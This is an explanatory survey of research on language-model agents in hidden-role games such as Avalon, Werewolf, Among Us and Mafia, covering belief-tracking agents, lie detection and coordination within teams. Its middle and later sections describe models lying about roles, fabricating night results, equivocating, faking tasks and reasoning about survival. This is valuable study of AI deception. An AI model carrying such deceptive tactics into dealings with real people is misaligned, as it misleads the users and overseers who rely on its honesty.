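### An Avalon agent that keeps its beliefs in a graph

Suppose a five-player game has two evil players. A mission with Alice and Bob fails, and then one with Carol and Dave fails. Each mission must have included an evil player, and there are only two, so Eve must be good. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) reports that two smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, missed this. The paper's own agent, GRAIL, leaves such deductions to a separate program.

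That program uses a factor graph, a network in which some nodes hold quantities and others, called factors, hold the rules or probabilities that connect them. In GRAIL's graph, the quantities are the six players' roles and each mission's team, vote and result. One factor enforces the rule that exactly two players are evil. Each player also has a factor that gives their probability of being evil, based on the missions and votes so far. A small neural network supplies these probabilities, so GRAIL doesn't need an assumed value for f. The network was trained on more than 100,000 games from Avalon websites, without the conversations, though a few thousand games would have been nearly as good for training.

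The program then passes numbers between the nodes until they settle, a method called belief propagation. GRAIL uses a version that compares the highest-weight deal in which a player is evil with the highest-weight deal in which that player is good. This handles strict rules well, but the result isn't quite a probability, because it ignores how many other deals also make the player evil or good. In the earlier example with one fail card and f = 0.8, these two deals both have a weight of 0.8 for player B, so the method would put B at 0.5 instead of 0.55.

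The language model reads the chat and the current beliefs, then outputs only whether suspicion of each player should increase, decrease or stay the same. The program converts this answer into a starting probability of 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5, respectively, where β is set by the researchers. An "increase" works like a likelihood ratio of (0.5 + β)/(0.5 − β), which is 1.5 for β = 0.1 and 3 for β = 0.25. The researchers kept β near zero in early rounds, when there is little evidence, and raised it later. They didn't ask for probabilities directly because language models often handle numbers badly.

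The language model also writes GRAIL's messages, but it doesn't vote. GRAIL always approves the first team, and after that a fixed rule approves a team only if every member's belief value is below 0.5. When GRAIL leads, it proposes the players it considers most likely to be good. The agent therefore can't reach a sound conclusion and then vote against it, as GPT-3.5 often seemed to do in *AVALONBENCH*.

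GRAIL plays only on the good side, in a six-player game without Merlin or the Assassin. Rahimirad and colleagues ran 20 games for each pairing of a good team and an evil team. Both GRAIL and ReCon used GPT-4.1 as their language model. The table gives the good team's win rate.

| Good team | Evil team: ReCon | Evil team: DeepSeek-R1 | Evil team: o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRAIL | 45% | 70% | 90% |
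| DeepSeek-R1 (full size) | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| ReCon | 15% | 50% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 5% | 25% | 50% |

GRAIL did about as well as the full-size DeepSeek-R1. Their results differed only against ReCon, by two games out of 20. GRAIL agents needed far less output, about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per game, compared with about 45,000 for the reasoning agents. The test may have suited GRAIL, because the prompt for the evil reasoning agents made sabotage their default choice, and against such opponents a mission without sabotage is strong evidence that its members are good.

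To see which parts of GRAIL mattered, the researchers ran 40 games with versions built on Llama 3.1 models of three sizes. The agent won 75% of its games using the graph alone, even with the smallest, 8-billion-parameter model. When it used only the language model's judgements, it did much worse as the model shrank. The complete agent beat both versions. But a small model's reading of the chat deserves little weight. When the researchers recalculated the beliefs with β raised from 0.05 to 0.25, accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.76 for the smallest model and stayed close to 0.89 for the largest.

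The human study had 44 participants, mostly in groups of three. Two humans played the evil side, and the third joined three AI agents on the good side. Nobody was told in advance that some players were AI. Each group played one game with GRAIL and one with o4-mini, in random order. The good side won 67% of the 15 games with GRAIL and 27% of the 15 with o4-mini. The difference is large, but with so few games it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Rahimirad and colleagues used o4-mini instead of GRAIL's strongest rival, DeepSeek-R1, because DeepSeek-R1 responded too slowly and unreliably for live play.

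GRAIL's votes distinguished good teams from bad ones more accurately than the humans' or o4-mini's votes. Participants also rated its comments as more helpful than the human players'. However, its messages were repetitive and often failed to explain its reasoning persuasively.

### When the model only sees the probabilities

In GRAIL, the probabilities directly control the votes. A less restrictive design shows the probabilities to the language model and lets it decide how to vote, but models don't always use them well.

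*CSP4SDG* (Kaijie Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to translate game logs into formal statements and a solver to rule out impossible role assignments and score the rest. On Avalon games between humans, seen from an ordinary good player's position, the solver gave players' true roles an average probability of 0.60. GPT-4o-mini, working from the chat and the public record, averaged 0.13, worse than the 0.33 expected from guessing. With the solver's probabilities added to its prompt, it averaged 0.12. Larger models of the time, such as GPT-4.1, did little better. In a set of Mafia games seen from the mafia's viewpoint, the solver could determine every role with certainty, but GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.89 even with the solver's answer in its prompt.

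A 2026 audit looked at what happens in complete games. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, gave agents in nine-player Werewolf an external table of role probabilities for every other player. Claims, votes, deaths and private discoveries each change the table according to

logit(new) = logit(old) + w × d × c,

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The weight w depends on the type of event, d on whether it counts for or against a role, and c on how credible the observer finds the source. Adding to the logarithm of the odds is the same as multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio. Here, though, the researchers chose the numbers by hand, so the results aren't exact Bayesian probabilities. The program saves the table after each update together with the event that caused it. It can then compare an agent's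 top suspect with the player whom the agent actually targets.

| Who sees the beliefs | Games | Good side wins | Top suspect is a werewolf | Action matches top suspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% | | |
| Everyone | 200 | 39.0% | 68.6% | 20.7% |
| Good side only | 150 | 25.3% | 49.3% | 37.0% |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% | 89.9% | 9.2% |

The good side's win rate almost doubled when everyone saw the beliefs, and this is unlikely to be due to chance. Better deductions by the good side don't seem to explain the increase, because showing beliefs only to the werewolves helped the good side more than showing them only to the good side. The good side's table was also weak at identifying werewolves. Its top suspect was a werewolf 49.3% of the time, compared with about 37.5% for a random choice, and the average probability it gave werewolves was only 0.043 higher than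 the average it gave other players.

Gao and colleagues leave the cause open. In the games without beliefs, the prompt was still structured around beliefs but contained none, which may have handicapped those agents. They haven't run a test with shuffled beliefs, which would show whether the content matters. When they repeated the condition in which everyone saw the beliefs, with more games running at once, the good side won only 30% of 100 games.

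The low match between beliefs and actions is partly due to pooling the two sides. A werewolf's top suspects are its own teammates, whom it has good reason not to target. The 37% for the good side is a fairer figure, but it counts only exact matches, so it misses cases where a belief narrowed the choice.

The clearest change was in the Witch's behaviour. Without beliefs, Witches used their poison 29 times in 200 games and killed a teammate 22 times. With beliefs, they used it 11 times and killed a teammate 4 times. They poisoned 7 werewolves in each condition, so the improvement came entirely from poisoning fewer teammates.

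Telling agents more forcefully to follow the table didn't help. In 80 games per version, their choices matched the table 28% of the time, up from 25%, and the good side's win rate fell from 41.2% to 36.2%, a difference well within the range of chance. The top suspect often scored barely higher than the next few players, so there was little to gain from following the table.

Agents that ignore an external table may still be acting on beliefs of their own. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, showed models Werewolf transcripts and asked 16 questions about whether a particular player was the werewolf, including requests for a probability, a vote and bets at various odds. They inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. This worked well for the most capable models, in Werewolf and in two unrelated domains, but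 much less well for weaker ones. For the best models, asking for a probability captured over 90% of the predictive power. It may therefore be enough to ask a strong model for its probabilities and apply a voting rule to them.

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, found that the beliefs of 21 models, collected during meetings in Among Us, were well calibrated: the probabilities the models stated roughly matched how often they were right. Calibration was less even in *Triadic Werewolf* (2026). When GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3.1 was almost certain that a player was being deceptive, it was right at least 99% of the time. But when the tested models stated a confidence of around 50–70%, they were right only about 24–39% of the time.

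### Where the calculation goes wrong

Multiplying likelihood ratios assumes that the statements are independent once the roles are fixed. Suppose the odds that B is evil start at 1.2, and two players accuse B, each accusation having a ratio of 2. If the accusations are independent, the odds rise to 4.8, a probability of 0.83. If the second player merely repeated the first, the correct odds are 2.4, a probability of 0.71. Players often repeat one another, and evil players can do so deliberately.

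Kaijie Xu and colleagues' solver is vulnerable to this problem. It multiplies a deal's score by the same large weight for every assertion that fits the deal, no matter who makes it, so three players repeating one claim count as three pieces of evidence. Xu and colleagues assume that assertions are truthful in their proof that the weighting works, and only four of their games with dialogue had a good player lying about a role.

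GRAIL's graph doesn't count statements this way, but the prompt for its language model describes disagreement with the group as a possible sign of evil. If the group is wrong, the one player who sees this will look suspicious. The prompt also includes an instruction to consider votes, which the neural network has already taken into account, so the same vote can count twice.

The agent may also have the wrong idea of how guilty players behave. *Triadic Werewolf* adds a Jester, a role that traditionally wins by getting voted out. In the first four rounds, Jesters drew suspicion scores of 0.72 to 0.80, close to the werewolves' 0.70 to 0.85 and far above the villagers' 0.25 to 0.38. Acting suspiciously is good evidence of being a werewolf only if nobody else has a reason to do it. Such assumptions are especially dangerous when a program treats them as certain, because once it gives an assignment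 of roles a probability of zero, no later evidence can raise it. Only the rules of the game should rule out an assignment completely.

Opponents can also learn what the agent expects and exploit it. Suppose A assumes f = 0.8, but the evil players have agreed never to sabotage the first mission. After B and C's mission succeeds, A estimates a 0.24 probability that B is evil. The correct figure is still 0.5, because the mission would have succeeded whoever was on it. Under a rule like GRAIL's, B now easily qualifies for the next team. The evil side has given up one mission to gain that trust. A later section covers how often language models do this.

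GRAIL's beliefs still separated good players from evil ones in games against humans, but less sharply than in games against AI, and Rahimirad and colleagues conclude that people were better at deceiving it. Training on newer games would help only until opponents changed their habits again. DeepRole trained by playing against itself, so its model of how others play has already adapted to its own strategy. But its training method is guaranteed to reach a stable solution only in two-player zero-sum games, and Avalon has at least five players.

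## How agents mislead the other team, and how well lies are detected

Researchers usually identify a lie by comparing a public statement with the speaker's role, information and private reasoning. Foaster, a French startup that ran a Werewolf tournament between language models in 2025, recorded every public message alongside the model's private reasoning. In one game, a werewolf played by the Chinese model Kimi-K2 accidentally revealed whom the werewolves had attacked that night. Nobody had died, so only the werewolves and the Witch could know this. When the others demanded an explanation, the werewolf falsely claimed to be the Witch. In its private reasoning, it called the claim its only way to survive and predicted that the real Witch might stay silent.

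Other false statements are harder to classify as lies or mistakes. In another Foaster game, with two werewolves and two villagers left, a werewolf claimed that the Witch had saved it the night before. The Witch, played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, had saved somebody else, but it publicly confirmed the werewolf's story and named its only remaining ally as a werewolf. A program that checked this statement against the game log could not distinguish it from a lie, because the Witch misstated its own action. But the statement lost the Witch the game, so the model more likely hallucinated, accepting the werewolf's confident story over its own record.

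A model's private reasoning can help separate these cases, but it may not reflect the real cause of a statement. A better test would adapt the method Zhang and colleagues used for gender. Researchers could give the model the same conversation but assign it a villager's role, then see whether it still makes the statement. Some researchers have also looked for lies in models' internal activations, which a later section covers.

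### From false claims to vague answers

False role claims and invented night results are the easiest lies to check. In one Foaster game, the real Seer exposed a werewolf played by Grok 4. The werewolf replied that it was the Seer and had found its accuser to be a werewolf. Its werewolf partner backed the story, a villager believed them, and the village voted out the real Seer.

Agents can mislead by withholding information or being vague, and checking their statements for falsehoods won't detect this. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) gives examples from Among Us. One player says it finished its tasks quickly but leaves out that a killing took place nearby. Another says it was near the storage room earlier but didn't really see what happened. To label such statements as deceptive, a researcher has to judge what the speaker should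 have said and what the listeners will conclude.

Casting suspicion can also work without a false statement of fact. In Foaster's version of Werewolf, where players can run for mayor, one candidate promised decisive leadership and then avoided taking a position. Two werewolves played by GPT-5 attacked the candidate for this real inconsistency. The candidate was the Seer, who was being cautious to avoid becoming a target, and the village voted the Seer out on the first day. The attack was still deceptive because the werewolves knew that their target was innocent, and any werewolf who calls a villager a werewolf is insincere in the same way, however good the argument.

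Sometimes a werewolf can mislead the village just by encouraging a suspicion that other players already hold. In one game, the Seer correctly accused the new mayor, a werewolf played by a faster version of Grok 4. The mayor called the accusation rushed and divisive, pointed to the growing suspicion of the Seer, and urged the others to vote the Seer out, which they did.

Werewolves can also give themselves away by revealing true information that an ordinary villager could not have. A werewolf played by Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to sound well informed by stating whom the Witch had saved. The GPT-5 villagers noticed that no ordinary villager could know this and voted the werewolf out.

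### Equivocation in Among Us

Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 text-based games of Among Us with four to eight players, all using Llama 3.2. They had Gemini sort deceptive statements into three types. Equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language, made up 91.2%, falsification 2.2%, and concealment 0.7%. The rest were missing or impossible to classify. In a sample of 50 statements, Gemini agreed with human coders 86% of the time, more often than two human coders agreed with each other (73%).

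Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages outright falsehoods but leaves models free to hedge. A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that impostors rarely made factual claims, so they had few chances to make false ones. About 98% of what they said was requests and proposals, such as suggesting which room to check next, and only 1.7% was assertions of fact. The published scheme also has no category for honest speech, so some ordinary vague talk may have counted as equivocation.

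None of the three types predicted who won. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections (a correlation of 0.56), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. However, games with more ejections also have more meetings, and so more talk of every kind.

### Scoring the speaker and the listeners separately

*WOLF* measures lying and detection separately by having speakers label their own statements and listeners judge them. In its 100 eight-player games, speakers also sorted their deceptive statements into omissions, distortions, misdirections and fabrications. According to the abstract, werewolves spoke deceptively in 31% of their turns. When listeners called a statement deceptive, they were right 71–73% of the time, but their overall accuracy was 52%.

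These numbers should be treated with caution because the abstract and the tables disagree. The abstract reports 7,320 statements, but the table of results by role covers only 324, about as many as ten games would produce at the reported average. In that table, werewolves labelled 76% of their own statements deceptive, and plain villagers labelled 71% of theirs deceptive. Villagers apparently counted hedging or holding something back as deception, so the labels barely distinguish the two teams.

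The listeners' precision also makes them look better at detecting lies than they were. About 72% of the judgements in *WOLF*'s accuracy table concern statements that the speaker had labelled deceptive, so a listener who flagged statements at random would have had a precision of about 72%. According to the table's counts, listeners flagged 57% of the deceptive statements and 44% of the honest ones, which is only slightly better than chance.

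The paper's own table contradicts its further conclusion that omissions escape notice more easily than fabrications. Listeners flagged 57.5% of omissions, 51.4% of honest statements and 40.1% of fabrications. There were only 28 fabrications, so the data probably don't settle the question. The evidence that suspicion becomes more accurate over time is also mixed. Average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% over the rounds, while suspicion of villagers stayed near 45%. But in a separate table of end-of-game suspicion, villagers suspected werewolves less (46%) than they suspected the Seer (54%). The werewolves won 70 games and the villagers 10, with no winner in the other 20.

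*Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of another hidden-information game, criticises *WOLF* for treating speakers' own reports of whether they were honest as the truth, which is a weaker standard than logged facts. Researchers could rescore at least the claims about roles and night results against the game log.

### One liar, one witness and one judge

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduce the problem to Mini-Mafia, a game small enough to describe with a formula. It has one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. On the only night, the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always investigates the mafioso. The three survivors discuss for two rounds and then vote without seeing one another's votes. The detective, who now knows who the mafioso is, has to convince the remaining villager, while the mafioso has to deny it. The villager's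 vote usually decides the result.

The formula for the mafioso's chance of winning, p, is

logit(p) = v × (m − d),

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows, and v is the villager's skill at telling them apart. If m − d is −1, a villager with v = 1 lets the mafioso win 27% of the time, and one with v = 2 only 12%. If v is 0, the villager is guessing and the mafioso wins half the time, however good or bad the other two are.

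Costa and Vicente estimated these values for ten models from 14,000 games, with 100 games for each of 140 combinations of models. On combinations left out of the fitting, the formula's mean squared error was 0.0073, compared with 0.0312 for always predicting 50%. That baseline is weak because the mafioso won only 35.4% of all games. The reported figures imply that always predicting 35.4% would have an error of about 0.010, so the formula is only modestly better than the best constant prediction.

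Accuracy still varied widely between models. Grok 3 Mini reached 85.7% as the villager, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 50.6%, no better than guessing. In one sample game, Claude Sonnet 4 said it was leaning toward believing the detective, then voted against the detective. It seems to have failed to act on its own judgement, as GPT-3.5 did in *AVALONBENCH*.

Revealing information mattered as much as lying. GPT-5 Mini, the best detective, revealed what it knew in the first round of 99.8% of its games. In 69.9% of its games, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role, which left the mafioso with little to lie about. Speaking last raised the mafioso's win rate from 35.4% to 41.5% and the detective's from 64.6% to 71.7%.

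The mafiosos nearly always responded to an accusation by accusing the detective in return, so m reflects how persuasively a model does this rather than how often it lies. And v may overstate how well a model would do in a normal game, where the Seer or detective may be dead or have investigated the wrong player.

### Are models harder to catch than people?

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 Mafia games between GPT-4o agents with 28 games between people. As in a group chat, the agents could choose when to speak instead of taking turns. GPT-4 Turbo then read the daytime transcripts, with roles removed, and guessed which two players were the mafia. Kao and colleagues treated lower accuracy as a sign of better deception.

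| Transcripts | At least one mafia member right | Expected from guessing | Both right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o games | 52.3% | 37.8% | 8.1% |
| Human games | 58.6% | 40.3% | 12.6% |

The evidence is weak for Kao and colleagues' conclusion that the models deceive better than people. The six-point difference in the first column is smaller than its standard error, even if we treat transcripts of the same game, cut off on different days, as independent. Guessing was also slightly easier in the human games, which had fewer players on average. On the fourth day the order reversed, although only 17 games lasted that long.

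The transcripts also differ in ways unrelated to lying. The agents averaged 110 words per message and the people six. Copies of one model tend to write alike, which may hide the mafia even if its members lie poorly. The study treats everything a mafia member says as a lie, so it measures how well a reader can identify a role, not how well they can spot a false statement. The people were paid recruits from an online work platform, so the comparison is weak evidence about skilled players.

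### Does the earlier conversation help?

Detecting a single deceptive message is harder than guessing a role, especially in Avalon, where players on the good team also have reasons to lie, even to their allies. *Looking Into The Past* (Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2026) tested lie detection on the human games that Stepputtis and colleagues had collected. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled each message true or deceptive, first from the message alone and then with all the earlier messages in the game.

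The dialogue history raised accuracy from 37.8% to 69.5%. But 82% of the messages were true, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored 82%. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure. It averages the accuracy on true messages and the accuracy on deceptive ones, so guessing scores 50%. The dialogue history raised balanced accuracy only from 52.0% to 52.5%.

The history mainly changed Gemini's default answer from "deceptive" to "true", and hardly improved its ability to tell deceptive messages from true ones. Without the history, it recognised about 74% of the deceptive messages but only 30% of the true ones. With it, the figures were about 26% and 79%. The labels may be part of the problem, since Clay and colleagues themselves found the messages difficult to label.

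This result comes from one older model, but detection is also uneven in newer tests. In *SocialGym* (2026), a benchmark with six hidden-role games, nine of ten models were not reliably better than chance at identifying opponents in at least one game. In Resistance, the game on which Avalon is based, the three GPT models did much better than chance, proposing a team containing a spy 43–53% of the time, compared with 79% for random teams.

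### Keeping up a deception

A model that can tell one convincing lie may still fail to maintain it. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) casts a model as the fascist leader in the sixth round of a game based on Secret Hitler, when other players demand to know its side. The model would probably lose if it admitted the truth, but might win if it lied. This tests whether a model will lie, but not whether it could maintain the lie for several more rounds.

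*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) studied complete games of Secret Hitler and found that models failed to sustain deception as fascists. Their games were about 40% shorter than those between people, and their moves scored negatively on Bauer's measure of impact on the game. Step-by-step reasoning and an internal memory didn't help, and fascist win rates were up to 23.2% lower with them. Llama 3.1 70B matched expert human votes 59.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for simple rule-based agents.

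The Foaster tournament seems to be evidence of the opposite. In each game, one of seven models played both werewolves and another played all four villagers. GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games, according to the news site The Decoder. Foaster also measured "manipulation success", how often the village votes out a villager instead of a werewolf.

| Model playing the werewolves | Day 1 | Day 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
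| GPT-5 | 93% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2 | 53% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 32% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 32% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14% | 0% |

All the models except GPT-5 did worse on the second day, so Foaster and Bauer agree for six of the seven. The tournament used the same rules, measure and mix of opponents for every model, so the choice of model alone can determine whether deception lasts or fails. Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024, so its failures are weak evidence about GPT-5 or anything newer. In *Hoodwinked* (2023), an early text game, the more advanced model was the more effective killer in 18 of 24 comparisons, perhaps because it deceived better in discussion.

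The length of the game probably matters too. A six-player Werewolf game often ends after two or three days. Secret Hitler usually takes more rounds, and each election and policy adds to the public record that a fascist's story has to fit.

Manipulation success is also an imprecise measure of deception. With six players alive, a random vote would remove a villager 67% of the time, or 60% after a night kill. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 60% on the first day could therefore have occurred without any manipulation, and the models below it did worse than chance. GPT-5's 93% is well above chance, but the measure doesn't count lies. As a werewolf, GPT-5 typically got itself elected mayor by promising orderly procedure and then accused villagers of not following it, which requires few false statements. Its opponents also included much weaker models, and none were human.

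Google DeepMind's Game Arena leaderboard gives even less direct evidence about lying. Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Flash joined Gemini 3 Pro in the top two places for Werewolf. Models play both sides and are rated on game results, so a model can rank highly by being a good villager. In the Foaster tournament, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an Elo rating of 1,360 as a villager but only 1,163 as a werewolf. Bauer compares models with people and rule-based agents, but both leaderboards rate models only against one another, so the top model could still be easy for a skilled person to catch.

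### Deceiving by action

Text games leave out many of the ways a player can mislead others. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of Among Us in the 3D game Minecraft for models that can process images. Each game has eight agents, two of them impostors. From 48 game logs, the researchers identified 23 kinds of deceptive act, such as pretending to do a task, waiting to kill until nobody is watching, not reporting a body and inventing an alibi. A language model then labelled these acts in hundreds of other games.

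In Ahn and colleagues' 192 games using GPT-4.1-mini or Qwen3.6-27B, pretending to do a task was the most common act, with 2,194 instances. In speech, falsification made up about 92% of the labelled acts and equivocation only about 1%, almost the reverse of what Milkowski and Weninger found. The two studies used different models, but they also used different definitions. Ahn and colleagues count accusing one's accuser as falsification and hedged speech as concealment. So it remains unclear whether models generally prefer vagueness to outright lies.

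A larger comparison covered 12 models in 1,152 games. The three most successful impostors faked tasks 12.6 times per game on average, 6.6 times as often as the three least successful. Stronger models may do more of everything the game rewards, so this doesn't show that faking tasks wins games. In the 192 earlier games, faking tasks barely correlated with winning (−0.07). The strongest correlations were for killing with witnesses in mind (0.43) and fleeing afterwards (0.41). Impostors win by killing, and only an impostor who has killed can flee the scene, so these correlations would exist even if the deception fooled nobody. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of the acts may reflect general skill at the game.

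Successful impostors deceived crewmates in different ways. Gemini 3 Flash won 70.8% of its games as an impostor, mostly using camouflage such as faked tasks, while Kimi-K2.5 won 66.7% with more false statements in meetings. The code around the model also affected the results. When GPT-4.1-mini played both sides, impostors won 60% of games against crewmates with one design for memory and planning, and 25% against crewmates with another.

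Impostors with only a first-person view made no kills in ten games, so the researchers gave all agents a map showing the other players' last known positions. Even with the map, crewmates rarely caught the impostors. Crewmates won 105 of the 192 games, 98 by finishing their tasks and only seven by voting out both impostors.

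## Cooperation among teammates who know each other

Werewolves have to mislead the villagers, but they can safely be honest with each other because they know each other's roles and win or lose together. Mistrust therefore can't explain poor cooperation among them. This makes the informed minority a cleaner test of cooperation than the villagers, who must first work out whom to cooperate with.

Good cooperation requires several things of such a team:

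- They need to share information. In Blood on the Clocktower, the lead evil player, called the Demon, learns three good characters that nobody holds. These are safe to claim, and the Demon's helpers, called minions, need them too. One kind of minion, the Spy, learns everyone's character and can tell the Demon whom to kill first.
- They need compatible cover stories. If one werewolf claims to be the Seer, the other has to know which night results the false Seer plans to announce.
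- They need to choose targets together. Killing the Seer helps more than killing a plain villager, but killing someone who has just accused a werewolf may make the accusation more believable.
- They need to coordinate votes. In the Foaster tournament, GPT-5 werewolves privately planned for a 2–1–1 split, in which their two votes would beat single votes for two other players.
- They need to decide whether to defend a teammate under suspicion or abandon them.

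### Coordination that gives the team away

Werewolves also have to hide their coordination, and several 2025 models did this badly, even with a private chat every night. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a game in which two Grok 4 werewolves were the only players to back one candidate for mayor, and each then rushed to defend the other. The villagers, played by Qwen3, noticed both patterns and voted out one werewolf, and the Witch poisoned the other the next night. In another game, two GPT-OSS-120B werewolves, given a last chance to defend themselves, both attacked the Witch in nearly the same words for saving the mayor.

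Copies of one model tend to produce the same arguments, so some of this echoing may happen without any agreement. It can happen among villagers too, and a werewolf can exploit it. In one game, a Gemini 2.5 Pro werewolf suggested that the player saved by the Witch should come forward. Three villagers, including the Seer, recognised this as a werewolf's tactic and said so in similar terms. The werewolf's partner ignored their reasoning, called the three a suspicious bloc and proposed voting out the Seer, and the village agreed.

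### When voting out a teammate is loyal

In that game, the defence rescued the teammate. When a defence fails, the defender often becomes the next suspect. A loyal werewolf should therefore vote against a teammate whenever

P(team wins | accuse) > P(team wins | defend).

Take the seven-player game again. Player 3, the Seer, has accused player 2, a werewolf, and six players are still alive. Suppose player 7 is the other werewolf and has to pick a side. The following numbers are invented:

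- A defence saves player 2 only 20% of the time. If it works, the werewolves win 90% of games.
- If the defence fails, the village suspects player 7 as well, and the werewolves win 20%.
- If player 7 joins the accusation, player 2 is certain to leave, but the village trusts player 7 more, and the werewolves win 50%.

Defending gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34, so accusing is better. Defending would be better if it saved player 2 more than about 43% of the time.

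The calculation also depends on how the villagers interpret the vote. If werewolves always desert a doomed teammate, player 7 gains little trust by doing so. If the werewolves' chance after an accusation fell from 50% to 30%, defending would be slightly better. Some models detect the tactic. In one Foaster game, a werewolf supported the vote against its partner, but a Grok 4 Witch recalled that the two had earlier voted for each other as mayor. The Witch concluded that their quarrel was staged, poisoned the survivor and won the game for the village.

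How much a team is hurt by sacrificing a member depends on the game. Losing one of two werewolves leaves a single player who must survive every remaining vote. In Blood on the Clocktower, the good team wins by executing the Demon, so the evil team can lose a minion and still win, and the loss matters less if the minion's power has already taken effect.

### Sacrifice or self-preservation

Language models have been voting against their teammates since the early experiments. In a game reported by Zelai Xu and colleagues, a werewolf voted against its partner, whom the Seer had accused. It reasoned that suspicion was already high and that the vote would preserve its disguise and the other players' trust, which were "crucial for us to win". A Gemini 2.5 Flash werewolf in the Foaster tournament reasoned that its single vote could not save its partner, and called voting with the majority a "strategic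 sacrifice" for its own survival and the team's eventual victory.

Foaster presents the second case as survival taking priority over loyalty, but neither case shows which of the two motivated the werewolf. Once one of two werewolves is out of the game, the team loses if the other dies, so a selfish werewolf and a loyal one both have reason to protect themselves.

Private reasoning about sacrifice is also weak evidence. One Qwen3 werewolf, about to be voted out, repeatedly tried to vote for itself, which the game didn't allow. It reasoned that appearing willing to sacrifice itself would earn it credibility, but credibility is of little use to a player about to leave the game.

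Better evidence would come from situations where the team's interest conflicts with the player's own survival. Researchers could look for players who volunteer to die when their death would help the team, or who risk their cover when a defence would probably save a partner. They could also save a game just before a vote and replay it many times with each choice. If a model keeps abandoning partners in positions where defending them wins more games, it is either protecting itself or misjudging the odds. Changing the rules so that only survivors share the victory would help separate these explanations. A model that plays for the team's result should sacrifice itself less often under the new rule, while one that plays only to survive should behave the same way under both.

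It is also unclear whether the habit wins games. Foaster describes a later version of Kimi-K2 as consistently sacrificing its partner to gain credibility, whereas the earlier version relied more on bold bluffs. The two versions had almost identical Elo ratings as werewolves, at 1,172 and 1,168.

### An early study of teamwork in Avalon

Lan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation*, tried to measure cooperation and conflict directly. They had GPT-3.5 play six-player Avalon, with Merlin, Percival and two ordinary good players against Morgana and the Assassin. Each agent summarised the game, analysed the other players, made a plan, chose an action and wrote a reply. After each game, it revised its strategy for its role and noted the strategies other players had used. The agents won nine of ten games as the good side and all ten as the evil side against Yuzhuang Xu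 and colleagues' Werewolf agents, which had been adapted to Avalon.

When playing evil, the new agents went on missions in 40.3% of rounds and played failure cards 84.0% of the time, compared with 33.1% and 36.5% for the adapted Werewolf agents. Lan and colleagues describe the new agents' style as aggressive, but aggression isn't necessarily good teamwork. When both evil players are on a mission, a second failure card only gives the good side more information, so in a well-coordinated pair one player would sometimes choose success. The program also counted unclear answers as failure cards, which may have raised the rate.

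Lan and colleagues measured teamwork by having ChatGPT label players' responses as showing trust in another player (teamwork), a lack of trust (confrontation) or ambivalence. Merlin, who knew which players were evil, often confronted them. Percival, who could not tell Merlin from Morgana, confronted both, even though Merlin was an ally. Ordinary good players tended to avoid confrontation. The adapted Werewolf agents behaved much the same in every role. The researchers also found that Merlin and Percival revealed too much of what they knew to the evil side in the first round.

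Evil players who hadn't learned from earlier games were too confrontational, while those who had learned expressed more trust. But the labels apply to what players said publicly. An evil player who praises a teammate in public may be strengthening their cover or exposing them both, and both cases are labeled "teamwork". Lan and colleagues expected the planning step to help agents decide when to sacrifice a teammate or themselves, but counting expressions of trust doesn't measure how well they made those decisions.

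Another test varied whom the evil agents analysed. They won nine of ten games when they analysed everyone, nine when they analysed only opponents, and eight when they analysed only teammates. Lan and colleagues conclude that analysing opponents matters most for the evil side. This is plausible, since evil players already know each other and still need to find Merlin, but the difference was only one game.

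### Two views of Blood on the Clocktower

Blood on the Clocktower gives an evil team much more to coordinate and lets its members talk privately. An early experiment tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus. Each night, the agents updated their notes and wrote five pieces of strategic advice for helping their team win. The advice was mostly self-centred and rarely went beyond plans such as persuading others to support a nomination. In the few dozen games the researcher read, no Demon told its teammates which three roles were safe to claim, and no Spy told the Demon which good players were most dangerous.

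The researcher then added advice to the prompt that evil players should message one another privately, the Demon should share the safe roles, and minions should reveal which characters they held. The evil players followed these suggestions but did little else. Spies still recorded their information in their own notes without sharing it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weakest player of the three, was the only model whose evil players contacted each other without this advice, and their messages had little substance. The models that reasoned better individually did not work better as a team. The researcher guessed that Claude's training had not involved working with other agents toward shared goals.

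Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, describes much more capable teams. In a tournament of 386 games, copies of one model played the whole good team and copies of another played the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 92% against it.

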